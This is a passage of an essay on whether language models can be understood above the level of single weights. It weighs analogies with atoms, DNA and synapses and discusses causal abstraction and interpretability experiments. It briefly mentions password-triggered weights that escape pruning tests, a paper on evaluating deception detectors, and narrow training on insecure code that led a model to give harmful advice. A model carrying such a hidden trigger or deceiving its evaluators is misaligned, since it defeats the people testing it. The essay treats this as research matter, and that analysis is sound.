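Identifying the exceptions requires running the model, not just reading the file. Yu and colleagues devised a method that runs the model on one prompt and looks for a layer where both the input and the output of the feed-forward network's last step contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight that connects them, and setting that weight to zero shows whether it matters. Wesel found that some spikes appeared with one prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so using many prompts is safer. For choosing which whole layers to keep on multiple-choice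 tasks, the work of Shi and colleagues suggests finding where the correct answer first emerges and keeping all the layers before that point.

These methods require looking at activations inside the model, but not working out what every parameter does. They show only that a parameter is unimportant for the behaviour being tested. For example, testing the pruned Llama only on multiple-choice questions would not have revealed its loss of arithmetic ability. Similarly, a weight that matters only when a prompt contains a particular password would seem unimportant in every experiment described here.

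## The comparison with atoms in living bodies

Premise 3 of the argument relies on AI Frontiers' comparison with weather, organisms and minds. An essay on Edge, a website that publishes scientists and other thinkers, explains the reasoning for living bodies in more detail, though it is about people and not AI. The essay argues that a powerful enough computer could in principle simulate every atom in a person and reproduce their experiences and emotions, "but to simulate something does not mean you understand the thing". It argues that we learn more from principles that experiments reveal at or near the system's own scale.

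Applied to language models, the argument has five steps:

1. A body consists of a vast number of atoms, and its behaviour follows from theirs.
2. Nobody can keep track of all those atoms.
3. Doctors and biologists still understand a great deal about bodies, using concepts such as cells, organs and infections.
4. A language model resembles a body in whatever respects make this possible.
5. So people can understand a model using concepts above the level of the parameter.

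The first three steps are true, so the argument depends on the fourth.

*'They're Made Out of Meat,' rewritten as a dialogue about LLMs* (Toohey, 2026) describes a comic version of the comparison, Max Leiter's reworking of a 1991 story in which aliens can't believe that humans think with meat. In Leiter's version, investigators open up a language model and find "just weights", and one of them refuses to believe in "thinking numbers". The joke is a good reply to anyone who says that a thing made of numbers can't hold a conversation, but it doesn't show how to understand such a thing.

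Edge's essay is also compatible with looking inside a model. Chemists explain acidity with principles from chemistry and "perhaps one level down", from atomic physics, but almost never from particle physics. The level just below a language model's behaviour would be inside the model, but well above individual weights.

### Counting the parts

We can estimate the number of atoms in a living thing from its volume. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics in atomistic model* describes a simulated cube of bacterial cytoplasm, the material inside a cell. The cube is 100 nanometres wide and contains 103 million atoms. A cubic micrometre would hold 1,000 such cubes, or about 10^11 atoms. Course notes from the Neher Lab (2020) list the volume of a bacterium as about one cubic micrometre and that of a mammalian cell as about 520 cubic micrometres.

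A calculation from mass gives the same answer. According to McCarty's *Recipe for a Cell*, the bacterium *E. coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram and is 70 per cent water. That much water contains about 7 × 10^10 atoms. The rest of the cell adds roughly 3 × 10^10 atoms, since it has about 10^10 carbon atoms and a little over two atoms of other elements for each one.

| What is counted | Approximate number | Basis |
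|---|---|---|
| Atoms in a human body | 7 × 10^27 | The density above, for a 70-litre body |
| Synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain | 10^14 | Common textbook estimate |
| Atoms in a human cell | 5 × 10^13 | The density above, with Neher Lab's volume |
| Cells in a human body | 3 × 10^13 | Common recent estimate; Edge has an older figure of 10^14 |
| Parameters in Kimi K3 | 2.8 × 10^12 | Given in the first section |
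| Atoms in a bacterium | 10^11 | The density above; McCarty's figures agree |
| Base pairs ("letters") in the human genome | 3 × 10^9 | Common textbook figure |

Kimi K3 has about 28 times as many parameters as a bacterium has atoms. A human body has about 2.5 million billion times as many atoms as Kimi K3 has parameters, yet a doctor can predict that a blocked coronary artery will damage the heart. A large number of parts therefore does not by itself make a system impossible to understand.

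Having fewer parts doesn't make a system easy to understand either. McCarty points out that biologists have a nearly complete catalogue of the molecules in *E. coli* but still can't build a working cell from them. Simulating a cell is also very hard. The simulation of the 100-nanometre cube covered 20 nanoseconds. According to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, *E. coli* takes 20 to 40 minutes to divide, at least 60 billion times as long.

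Researchers can model more of a cell if they leave out some detail. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) showed how to model a bacterium with an unusually small genome by treating small groups of atoms as single particles. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model of the same organism with 7,193 proteins. To keep the computing manageable, this model has half the cell's real diameter, and so about an eighth of its volume. *Recent Progress in Modeling and Simulation of Biomolecular Crowding and Condensation* notes that most structural models of whole cells are still limited to bacteria and similar organisms.

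Language models are far easier to experiment on than living bodies. Anyone who has the weights can run the whole model, change any weight, see what happens and then restore the original. No biologist can do that with the atoms of a living patient. Meteorologists and biologists work at higher levels partly because they can't measure or simulate every particle, and that reason doesn't apply to a language model. The remaining reason to study a model at a higher level is that nobody can take in trillions of numbers.

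### Interchangeable atoms

Two carbon atoms of the same isotope are identical, so swapping them makes no difference to a body. Bodies constantly replace their atoms. An adult exchanges about half of the water in their body in roughly ten days, although some material, such as tooth enamel, stays for decades. The arrangement persists as the atoms are replaced, so a doctor doesn't need to know which atoms a patient has.

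Weights with different values are not interchangeable. The eight-parameter network from the first section is stored as 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2 and computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Swapping the first and last numbers makes the network output its second input instead. Swapping two of the 1s changes nothing because they are equal.

A weight's value corresponds to part of the arrangement of a body's atoms, rather than to the atoms themselves. Copying a model's file to another computer is the equivalent of replacing a body's atoms. The new computer is made of different atoms, but the model behaves the same apart from small rounding differences. So nobody needs to know about the individual atoms in the chips to understand a language model, but this doesn't show that the weights can be ignored too.

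A defender of the analogy could reply that doctors ignore most of the arrangement too. A surgeon doesn't know the position of every molecule in a patient's liver. That is a better comparison, but the defender would still have to explain why so much of the arrangement can be ignored.

### Averages over many parts

One reason is averaging. If someone tosses 100 coins, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 coins, the typical difference is half a percentage point. In general, the average of N independent parts varies by about 1/√N as much as a single part does.

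A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so its average properties vary randomly by roughly six parts in a trillion. This is why a gas has a steady pressure that follows a simple law, and why meteorologists can treat air as a smooth fluid.

The rule fails if the parts depend on one another. Suppose each part varies by an amount s, and the average correlation between pairs is r. The average then typically varies by:

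s × √(1/N + r(1 − 1/N))

With r = 0, this is the 1/√N rule. With r = 0.01, the variation never falls below a tenth of s, even for trillions of parts. Weights start out as independent random numbers, but training adjusts each one to suit the others. A language model also doesn't simply average its weights, since shuffling them would keep their average the same but destroy the model. One term in a sum can also be far larger than all the others, as super weights show.

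Averaging probably helps explain why rounding the weights does so little harm. In a sum of 7,168 terms of similar size, independent rounding errors partly cancel, so they typically add up to only about 85 (√7,168) times one error.

Averages determine some properties of a living body, such as its temperature, but others depend on exactly how its parts are arranged. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger made this point about genes in *What Is Life?* (1944). He estimated that a gene contains at most a few million atoms. By the 1/√N rule, an average over a million atoms would vary by about one part in a thousand, which is far too much to explain how faithfully families pass on traits over centuries. He concluded that genes owe their stability to a definite molecular structure.

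### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence

Krakauer and colleagues draw a distinction that shows the main weakness of the comparison. In "knowledge-out" emergence, large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts interact by simple rules and produce something complex. For instance, a quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. The voltage comes from how silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected the atoms to produce it.

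Krakauer and colleagues class both organisms and language models as "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a complex environment through evolution or learning. That process changes every component "on an individual basis", so these systems, unlike a gas, don't automatically have a simple description.

*'Generic' physical mechanisms of morphogenesis and pattern formation* (Newman and Comper, 1990) distinguishes "generic" from "genetic" mechanisms in biology. Generic mechanisms, such as gravity and surface tension, also work in non-living matter. Genetic mechanisms are highly evolved, machine-like processes, such as the molecular motors that move parts of a cell.

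Both general physical effects and evolved molecules shape a developing body. If researchers mix cells from two tissues, the cells slide past one another, stick more strongly to their own type and gradually separate, much as oil separates from water. A biologist can predict this from how strongly the cells adhere, without knowing every molecule, although the adhesive molecules are products of evolution. Newman argues in *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution* (2019) that physical properties such as adhesion account for many features of animal bodies, including layers, hollow spaces and segments.

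Bodies and language models both contain knowledge, from evolution and training respectively, but atoms and weights have different roles in them. Atoms behave the same way in a body as in a rock, and evolution doesn't change them. Training does adjust a model's weights, which store what the model has learned. The analogy therefore compares parts of a body that hold no knowledge with parts of a model that do.

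Higher-level understanding of language models may still be possible. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can have simple global descriptions, such as flocks of birds, which programmers can imitate with three rules: keep your distance, fly in the same direction as your neighbours and stay close to the group. But they also describe an extreme case in which a system has an internal variable for every detail of its environment, so no simpler internal description forms. With a language model, unlike a gas, researchers have to find out which of these cases a particular ability resembles.

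### DNA bases and synapses as alternatives

DNA bases and synapses resemble a model's weights more than atoms do. Like a model's file, a genome is a long sequence that people can store on a computer, copy and edit. Evolution set much of it by trial and error. Biologists can read nearly every base, but Quanta Magazine's *The Poetry Fan Who Taught an LLM to Read and Write DNA* (2025) reports that they are still struggling to understand the "grammar" of DNA, and that many regions don't code for proteins. Similarly, researchers can know a parameter's value without knowing what it does.

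However, a genome guides how a body and brain develop, whereas a model's weights are the result of its learning. Each DNA base is one of four, so it holds two bits of information, and the human genome holds about 6 billion bits. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses would take some 16,000 times as much information as the genome contains, so development and experience must determine most of the synapses' individual strengths.

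Synapses are therefore the better comparison for what weights do. A synapse affects how strongly one neuron influences another, learning changes it, and what a person knows depends on the pattern of many synapses. But people can't read or set synapses as they can weights. Researchers have mapped the connections in a fruit fly's brain, but not in a human one, and such a map doesn't fully reveal how strong the connections are. Synapses also keep changing during use, while a model's weights stay fixed after training.

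Comparing a model's parameters to synapses or DNA does not make it obvious that people can ignore individual parameters. Psychologists predict a lot about people without examining their synapses, which supports the analogy with atoms, but geneticists spend much of their time finding out what particular stretches of DNA do.

### One changed base

In sickle-cell disease, the effects of a single altered base spread through the whole body. The change is in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. It causes illness through a series of steps:

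1. The base A becomes T at one position in the gene.
2. The cell therefore builds a haemoglobin chain with the amino acid valine in place of glutamic acid.
3. When the altered haemoglobin gives up its oxygen, its molecules stick together in long fibres.
4. The fibres make red blood cells stiff and often bend them into a sickle shape.
5. The stiff cells block small blood vessels, causing severe pain and damaging organs.

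People who inherit the change from both parents have the disease, while those with one copy usually have no symptoms. Most single-base changes do far less. A typical person's DNA differs from the reference genome at four to five million positions, mostly without noticeable effect. Much as with a model's weights, nobody can tell which changes matter from the base alone.

One base can do so much harm because the body uses it so many times. Cells copy the altered gene whenever they divide, and every new red blood cell develops from a cell that contains it. Similarly, the software applies many of a model's weights to every token of every prompt. Altering one of these weights is therefore more like changing an instruction that the body follows trillions of times than like moving one atom.

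Knowing that an A in a patient's DNA became a T would not tell a doctor why the patient is in pain unless the doctor also knew the steps between the two. *Angry Atoms*, an essay on Read the Sequences, similarly argues that saying anger "is made out of atoms" does not explain it. The essay's example of a real explanation is a chess program that considers each possible move and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions and works back to the best move. Someone who knows this understands how transistors can play chess, although nobody could picture what all the transistors are doing.

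### How biologists came to understand bodies

Biologists worked out how sickle-cell disease arises by examining the components of blood as well as by observing patients. In 1910, doctor James Herrick described sickle-shaped cells he had seen under a microscope in a patient's blood. In 1949, Linus Pauling and his colleagues found that patients' haemoglobin carried a different electric charge from other people's. In the late 1950s, Vernon Ingram cut the protein into fragments and found the one amino acid that differed.

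Doctors might have learned to predict attacks of sickle-cell pain just by watching patients, but they could hardly have designed Casgevy that way. This treatment, which regulators first approved in 2023, edits a stretch of DNA away from the faulty base so that the patient makes more fetal haemoglobin, which interferes with the fibres that sickle haemoglobin forms. To develop it, researchers had to know how the fibres form and what controls fetal haemoglobin, but not what every base in the genome does.

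The study of how bodies form has a similar history. *Collective behavior and self-organization in neural rosette morphogenesis* credits Wilhelm His and Wilhelm Roux, who experimented on embryos in the late nineteenth century, with turning the field towards mechanisms. Today some biologists think the field has concentrated too much on molecules. *Roadmap for the multiscale coupling of biochemical and mechanical signals during development* argues that if forces acting across many cells shape organs, analysing molecules and single cells won't be enough to explain how organs form. It still recommends studying molecules, because they probably make the process more reliable.

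McCormick's *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* describes an experiment in the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory, where researchers briefly disrupted the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells. The worm grew a second head where its tail should have been. When the researchers cut off both heads, two more grew back. This supports working above the level of the parts, since the researchers changed the worm's body plan without editing its genes. But they had to measure and disturb signals inside the worm, which nobody could have discovered just by watching worms swim.

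Step 3 of the analogy is true, but it needs more detail. A doctor can treat patients without a list of their atoms because earlier researchers opened bodies and found the organs, cells and chemical pathways. If language models are like bodies, this is a reason to look inside them for parts larger than single parameters but smaller than the whole model.

### Prediction without a list of parts

Some biologists now hope to do without much of this intermediate knowledge. In *The new era of predictive biology*, Kimmel (2026) argues that systems biologists have tried to map all the interactions in a cell but have failed to get much beyond the simplest ones. He proposes training machine-learning models on past experiments and using them to predict the results of new ones. In his view, predicting a system's future state is a form of understanding.

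One of Kimmel's examples is the search for a stretch of 100 bases that makes a gene as active as possible. There are 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60. Biologists usually start from sequences that already work and try small changes, so they may never come near the best one. Kimmel suggests measuring thousands of random sequences, training a model on the results and using it to search the rest.

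Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, according to ScienceBlog's *DNA Has a Language*. A student journal at Bowdoin College reports that the model predicts with over 90 per cent accuracy whether a change in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is harmless or potentially harmful.

This is useful, but a prediction that a change is harmful isn't enough to work out how to treat it. For sickle-cell disease, finding a treatment required knowledge of the fibres. Evo 2 is also a large neural network, so a biologist who relies on it has replaced one system that is hard to understand with another.

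Kimmel's definition of understanding as prediction would oddly imply that everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 already understands it, because they can predict its answers by running it. Prediction is valuable to biologists because experiments on cells are slow and expensive, but running a language model is cheap. The closest equivalent to Kimmel's proposal would be a second model that searches the enormous number of possible prompts for those likely to cause a failure. That could work without any explanation of the weights, but the second model would be least reliable for failures unlike any it had learned from.

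### Models as organisms

Some AI researchers study language models as if they were unfamiliar organisms, *MIT Technology Review* reported in January 2026. Jeffrey writes in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that they observe behaviour, trace signals inside the model and map which regions do what, without assuming a tidy underlying logic. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes models as grown rather than built. In Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, he calls the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and contrasts it with mathematics and physics.

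Much of this work is mechanistic interpretability. AI Frontiers uses biology to argue against this approach. Futurism compares the researchers' tools to the MRI scans doctors use to study brains. AI Frontiers replies that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison better suits its own higher-level approach. Both sides want to look inside the model, and they disagree mainly about how much detail they need.

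Jeffrey describes how Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model and found that it used different internal mechanisms for "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red", instead of checking both against a single record of the facts. Someone who saw only the model's correct answers would have had no reason to suspect this. The finding may help explain why models contradict themselves.

Researchers at OpenAI found that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could also make it sarcastic or toxic and lead it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Testers could notice this change from the model's answers alone. The researchers then looked inside the model and found that the training had increased activity in regions associated with several kinds of bad behaviour, including some the training had never targeted.

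## What it is to understand a model

People mean at least four different things when they say they understand a system, and each has its own test. One is being able to predict what the system will do, which Kimmel treats as a form of understanding.

| What the person can do | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict what the model will output | Write down its answers to new inputs without running it, then count how many are right |
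| Explain why it gave an output | Say what inside the model made the difference and what would have happened otherwise, then make that change and look |
| Change its behaviour as intended | Make the change and check that the target behaviour changed while the rest stayed the same |
| Guarantee what it will not do | Prove the claim for every input in a stated set, where one counterexample is enough to refute it |

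A person can have one of these abilities without the others. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on two-digit addition at 99.1 per cent, so anyone who can add can predict nearly all its answers without knowing how it produces them.

The researchers could also change the model's answers without having explained how it adds. By altering a small part of the activations in one layer, they could shift a result by ten, as if the carried 1 were missing, so that 27 + 64 gave 81. When they deleted that part altogether, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needs it to add, although it had seemed to be where the model records the carry.

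Someone could test the model on all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, using one fixed wording and always taking the model's most likely answer, and list the mistakes (about 73, if the accuracy is the same throughout). They could then guarantee that the model gets all the remaining sums right in that wording, without knowing anything about its method. Nor does an explanation of the method automatically provide a guarantee, as with the modular-addition network.

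### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves (the computational level), what steps it follows and how it represents information (the algorithmic level), and what physical parts carry out those steps (the implementation level). He argued that nobody could explain bird flight by studying feathers without knowing some aerodynamics.

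At the computational level, the two-unit network finds out whether exactly one input is on. At the algorithmic level, it counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if both are. The implementation is whatever chip does the arithmetic. The alternative network from the first section, relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1), solves the same problem with a different algorithm, so even a complete description at the computational level doesn't determine which algorithm a network uses.

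A language model's first problem is to predict the next token, and later training adds the problem of giving answers that people approve of. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting with the problem a model is trained to solve, because people understand the training objective well and can work out from it what the finished model is likely to do. For example, a model trained to predict the next token should handle common phrases better than rare ones.

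*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes mechanistic interpretability as aiming at the algorithmic level. But researchers can also gather evidence about algorithms without looking inside the model, by analysing its systematic errors. If most of a model's wrong sums were too small by ten, that would suggest a problem with carrying.

An explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that neural networks learn to approximate symbolic systems such as languages, computer code and mathematics. Rules of grammar may therefore describe what a model has learned to do even if the model never applies them internally.

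Individual parameters don't fit neatly into Marr's scheme. A weight is closer to a detail of how one copy of the algorithm is written down. It isn't part of the algorithm itself, because swapping or rescaling units changes the weights while the method stays the same. It isn't hardware either, because the same weights run on different chips.

### Dennett's stances and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. The design stance is to assume that the system will do what it is for, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance is to treat the system as having beliefs and goals, and to work out what it would rationally do.

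People can take all three stances toward a language model. An engineer could in principle take the physical stance by following the voltages in the chips. A customer takes the design stance by expecting a chat assistant to answer a question because its developers trained it to. A user takes the intentional stance by reasoning that the model thinks they are a beginner, so it will avoid jargon.

The intentional stance doesn't require the user to settle whether a model has a mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's pragmatic standard, under which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict its behaviour. The paper warns that this works less well for language models than for humans or animals, because what a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation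 as an instruction to play a role. It also allows that a system could fit an intentional description very well without containing any accessible record of the belief. The intentional stance can therefore help people predict a model's behaviour without explaining it.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that such higher-level descriptions pick out a real pattern if they describe the data more briefly than a point-by-point list. Over 4,000 steps, a glider in the Game of Life occupies 20,000 cell positions (five at each step), but a starting position and a rule for diagonal movement are enough to specify them all. The description may also have exceptions. "Llama gives the correct sum, except in these 73 cases" is far shorter than a list of 8,100 answers, so the model's ability to add is a real, though imperfect, pattern by this standard.

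*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the idea to language. It argues that linguistic theory can describe something real in a brain or a neural network without matching any hard-coded circuit there. That seems right, and it supports the modest claim that people can understand a model at the level of its behaviour. But patterns in a network's behaviour can't reveal which algorithm it uses.

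### Causal abstraction

Having all the weights doesn't show anyone how a network works, so Geiger and colleagues ask when a procedure simple enough for people to follow counts as a faithful description of it. The theory of causal abstraction answers this by comparing two calculations:

1. Change something inside the network, run it, and summarise the result in the terms of the simple procedure.
2. Make the corresponding change to the simple procedure, and run that.

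If the results agree for every change in an agreed set, the procedure is a correct higher-level account of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the simple procedure. The letter i stands for a change to the network, ω translates that change into a change to the procedure, and τ summarises the network's state. Carroll and Parola's test for emergence also compares two calculations, but this test requires them to agree both when the system runs undisturbed and when somebody interferes with it.

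The procedure "answer yes if at least one input is on, but not both" has two internal variables, "at least one" and "both". We can translate the two-unit network into this procedure by counting "at least one" as true when the first unit is above 0, "both" as true when the second unit is above 0, and the answer as yes when the output is above 0.

| First unit | Second unit | Network's output | Summary of output | "At least one" | "Both" | Procedure's answer |
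|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | False | False | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No | True | True | No |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | True | False | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | No | True | True | No |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | No | False | True | No |

The top three rows occur in normal use, and the others occur only when someone intervenes. For instance, someone could set both inputs to 1 but force the second unit to 0, the value it has when only one input is on. The network then outputs 2, which counts as yes. Making "both" false in the procedure also gives yes. The two columns of answers agree in every row, so the account is correct for every change that sets the two units to values they normally take.

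The hidden units have the values 1 and 0 whether only x1 or only x2 is on, so the hidden layer cannot record which input was on. This rules out a rival account, in which the network checks whether x1 alone is on, then whether x2 alone is on, and answers yes if either is true. That account also gets all four normal answers right, but it describes the alternative network.

In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own set of neurons. Suppose a network uses two quantities, p and q, but one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Changing either neuron alters both quantities. A researcher can recover p with a linear map, in this case by adding the two activations and halving the sum, and can then change p without changing q.

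Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are both alike or both unlike. Two circles and two squares count as a match, because the objects within each pair are alike. The obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. An earlier study could not find those intermediate results in any set of neurons, but found them after applying a rotation, which is a kind of linear map, to the space of activations.

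### When any explanation fits

Allowing more complicated maps creates a problem because, if researchers may use any map, every neural network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this under fairly weak assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

One of the assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations. The two-unit network violates it, which is why no map can make the rival account fit. In a language model, different texts almost always produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activations and then replace them with whatever activations produce the answer that the proposed algorithm requires.

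The experiments went further than the proof. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to the other, and the model should fill in "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Sutter's team tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using a small neural network as the map. Even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, passed the intervention test 100 per cent of the time, evidently because of the map.

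Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map at all, a successful match means nothing.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They grant that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that every such claim is a good explanation. People want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't tried. For example, if a child matches pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness, the child should also be able to match pairs of arrows pointing up or down. If the child can't, the explanation was too general.

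The experiment with names supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Testing on new cases can therefore show that a map has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't determine in advance which maps researchers should allow.

Linear maps can mislead too, as the work on Llama's addition shows. One direction in the activations (a fixed combination of them) separates sums with a carry from sums without one. Changing the activations along another direction raises or lowers the answer by ten. Sutter's team found a linear map that links the two directions, so that copying activations from a sum without a carry lowers the answer by ten. They call the result a parasite feature, because it relies on two directions that the model itself doesn't connect.

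Several findings support their interpretation. The two directions were at right angles, whereas in genuine grammatical agreement they could line up. The same method could also tie the carry to shifts of amounts other than ten, which have nothing to do with carrying. In another model, the researchers tied the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have.

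The deletion test is less conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Still, anyone who claims to have found the carry should show both that changing it changes the answer and that removing it makes the model worse at addition.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Causal abstraction can test an explanation only after someone has proposed it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) investigated whether complete data and standard neuroscience methods would lead researchers to the correct explanation. They studied a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

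An engineer would explain that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, the chip might add the numbers in two registers (small stores that each hold one number) and save the result. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The neuroscientific methods found plenty of structure but nothing like this description:

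- Disabling one transistor at a time had no effect on any game for 1,565 of them, and stopped all three games for 1,560. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. A researcher might announce the discovery of a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", but transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game.
- Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, as some neurons respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined did not directly control brightness.
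- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain. They were by-products of the computation.
- A method for inferring which regions influence which others got some connections right, such as the effect of the registers on the part that accumulates results, and missed the influence in the other direction.
- A statistical summary of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing. These are real parts of the design, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

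This suggests that cataloguing a language model's parts is not enough to understand it. Knowing every connection made it possible to simulate the system perfectly, and therefore to predict its behaviour, without explaining it. Disabling parts one at a time, as researchers do when they prune a model, shows which parts a behaviour depends on but not what those parts do.

Studying the chip from outside would hardly have worked better. Someone who watched the screen could learn the rules of the games, but not that the chip has registers or an adder. The engineer explains the chip mostly through such intermediate parts and ignores what individual transistors do. This supports the view that people can understand a large system without knowing what each of its smallest parts does.

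The experiment was a harder test than it needed to be. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so the chip only started them, and each game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have given more meaningful results if the chip had been running a single repeated operation. They also expect that a correct guess about the structure would be fairly easy to test. Researchers can isolate an operation in a language model by comparing prompts that differ only in whether a sum needs a carry.

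However, engineers designed the chip in tidy modules, and training a language model may not produce any. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) shows that some systems can be described simply. It describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify its state. But that network was linear and far simpler than a language model.

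### Whether a short explanation can be complete

AI Frontiers argues that nobody can shorten terabytes of weights to a paragraph without losing the "long tail" of unusual cases. It accepts that people can summarise a model by identifying its main features, but much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the situations in which a model does something dangerous, so AI Frontiers concludes that an explanation that can't anticipate them is much less useful for safety. It also cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that looking for explanations leads learners to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

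Rounding the weights doesn't solve this problem, because even a file a quarter of the size would be hundreds of millions of times as long as a paragraph.

The argument is strong against the hope for a single short account of everything a model does, but nobody understands a microprocessor that way either. An engineer knows the overall plan and looks up the details of a component, such as the adder, when they matter. Similarly, a person could understand how a model retrieves facts without memorising the facts.

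How much the cases a summary misses matter also depends on the kind of understanding someone wants. The summary "Llama gives the correct sum" predicts 99 per cent of the answers, but it is useless as a guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover the exceptions. The approach that AI Frontiers prefers has the same problem. A pattern across many neurons that researchers label "honesty" is also a short summary, and it can fail in unusual cases.

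Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree that compact descriptions of trained networks may be impossible, but they look for a compact description in the code that specifies how a network learns. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Those lines specify the architecture (how the units connect), the loss and the learning rule. People understand them, teach them to students and adapt them to new problems. Together with the training data, they produce the millions of weights that nobody can read.

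Lillicrap and Kording compare two games to show why a network's weights might be hard to summarise. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. A few rules help, but however many a player learns, the rest still contain a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording expect general intelligence to be more like Go, because much of the world consists of arbitrary details. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but they couldn't have deduced this from any principle.

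They are probably right about facts of that kind. But they wrote before researchers worked out the modular-addition network, which can be explained compactly. They allowed for such explanations, saying that an intermediate language for describing trained networks might one day exist.

Their alternative is also less compact than it sounds, because the recipe includes the data. Chinchilla's training text would take a person nearly 9,000 years to read at five tokens a second. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward way. They offer a short account of how the data become weights.

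That account is very useful for building models and changing them by further training. Combined with the model's size and the amount of data, it also lets people predict the loss. It doesn't explain a particular answer, and Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments showed that it can't determine every answer.

Neither argument rules out a fairly complete explanation of one narrow behaviour. A security officer who wants to know whether an agent will ever delete the wrong files has to account for the unusual cases that lead to deletion, but can leave out what the model has learned about unrelated subjects.

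## What can be learned from behaviour alone, and what it misses

The companies behind the leading models keep the weights private, so most people can study these models only by giving them text and reading the replies. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues that researchers should start with behaviour even when they have the weights.

### Cataloguing behaviours first

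Holtzman and colleagues imagine that a company releases a model called the Newformer, which beats every transformer on almost every benchmark but has a completely different design. Nobody can afford to train it again, and smaller versions don't show the same abilities. Methods that rely on attention would be useless, but researchers could still test whether the model repeats phrases more often than its training text does, or whether it copies names from its prompt. Something similar happened when the field moved from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers before anyone had a full theory of how LSTM language models worked.

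Holtzman and colleagues want a catalogue of behaviours. They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input, such as whether a prompt will make the model repeat itself endlessly. A good rule is short and removes a lot of uncertainty about that feature.

Uncertainty can be measured in bits. If a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions, someone with no other information faces one bit of uncertainty about each answer. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether it predicts "yes" or "no", reduces this to about 0.47 bits. Holtzman and colleagues score each rule by adding its length to a multiple of the uncertainty it leaves, and look for the rule with the lowest score. By this measure the model itself is a poor explanation of its own behaviour, because writing it down takes trillions of numbers.

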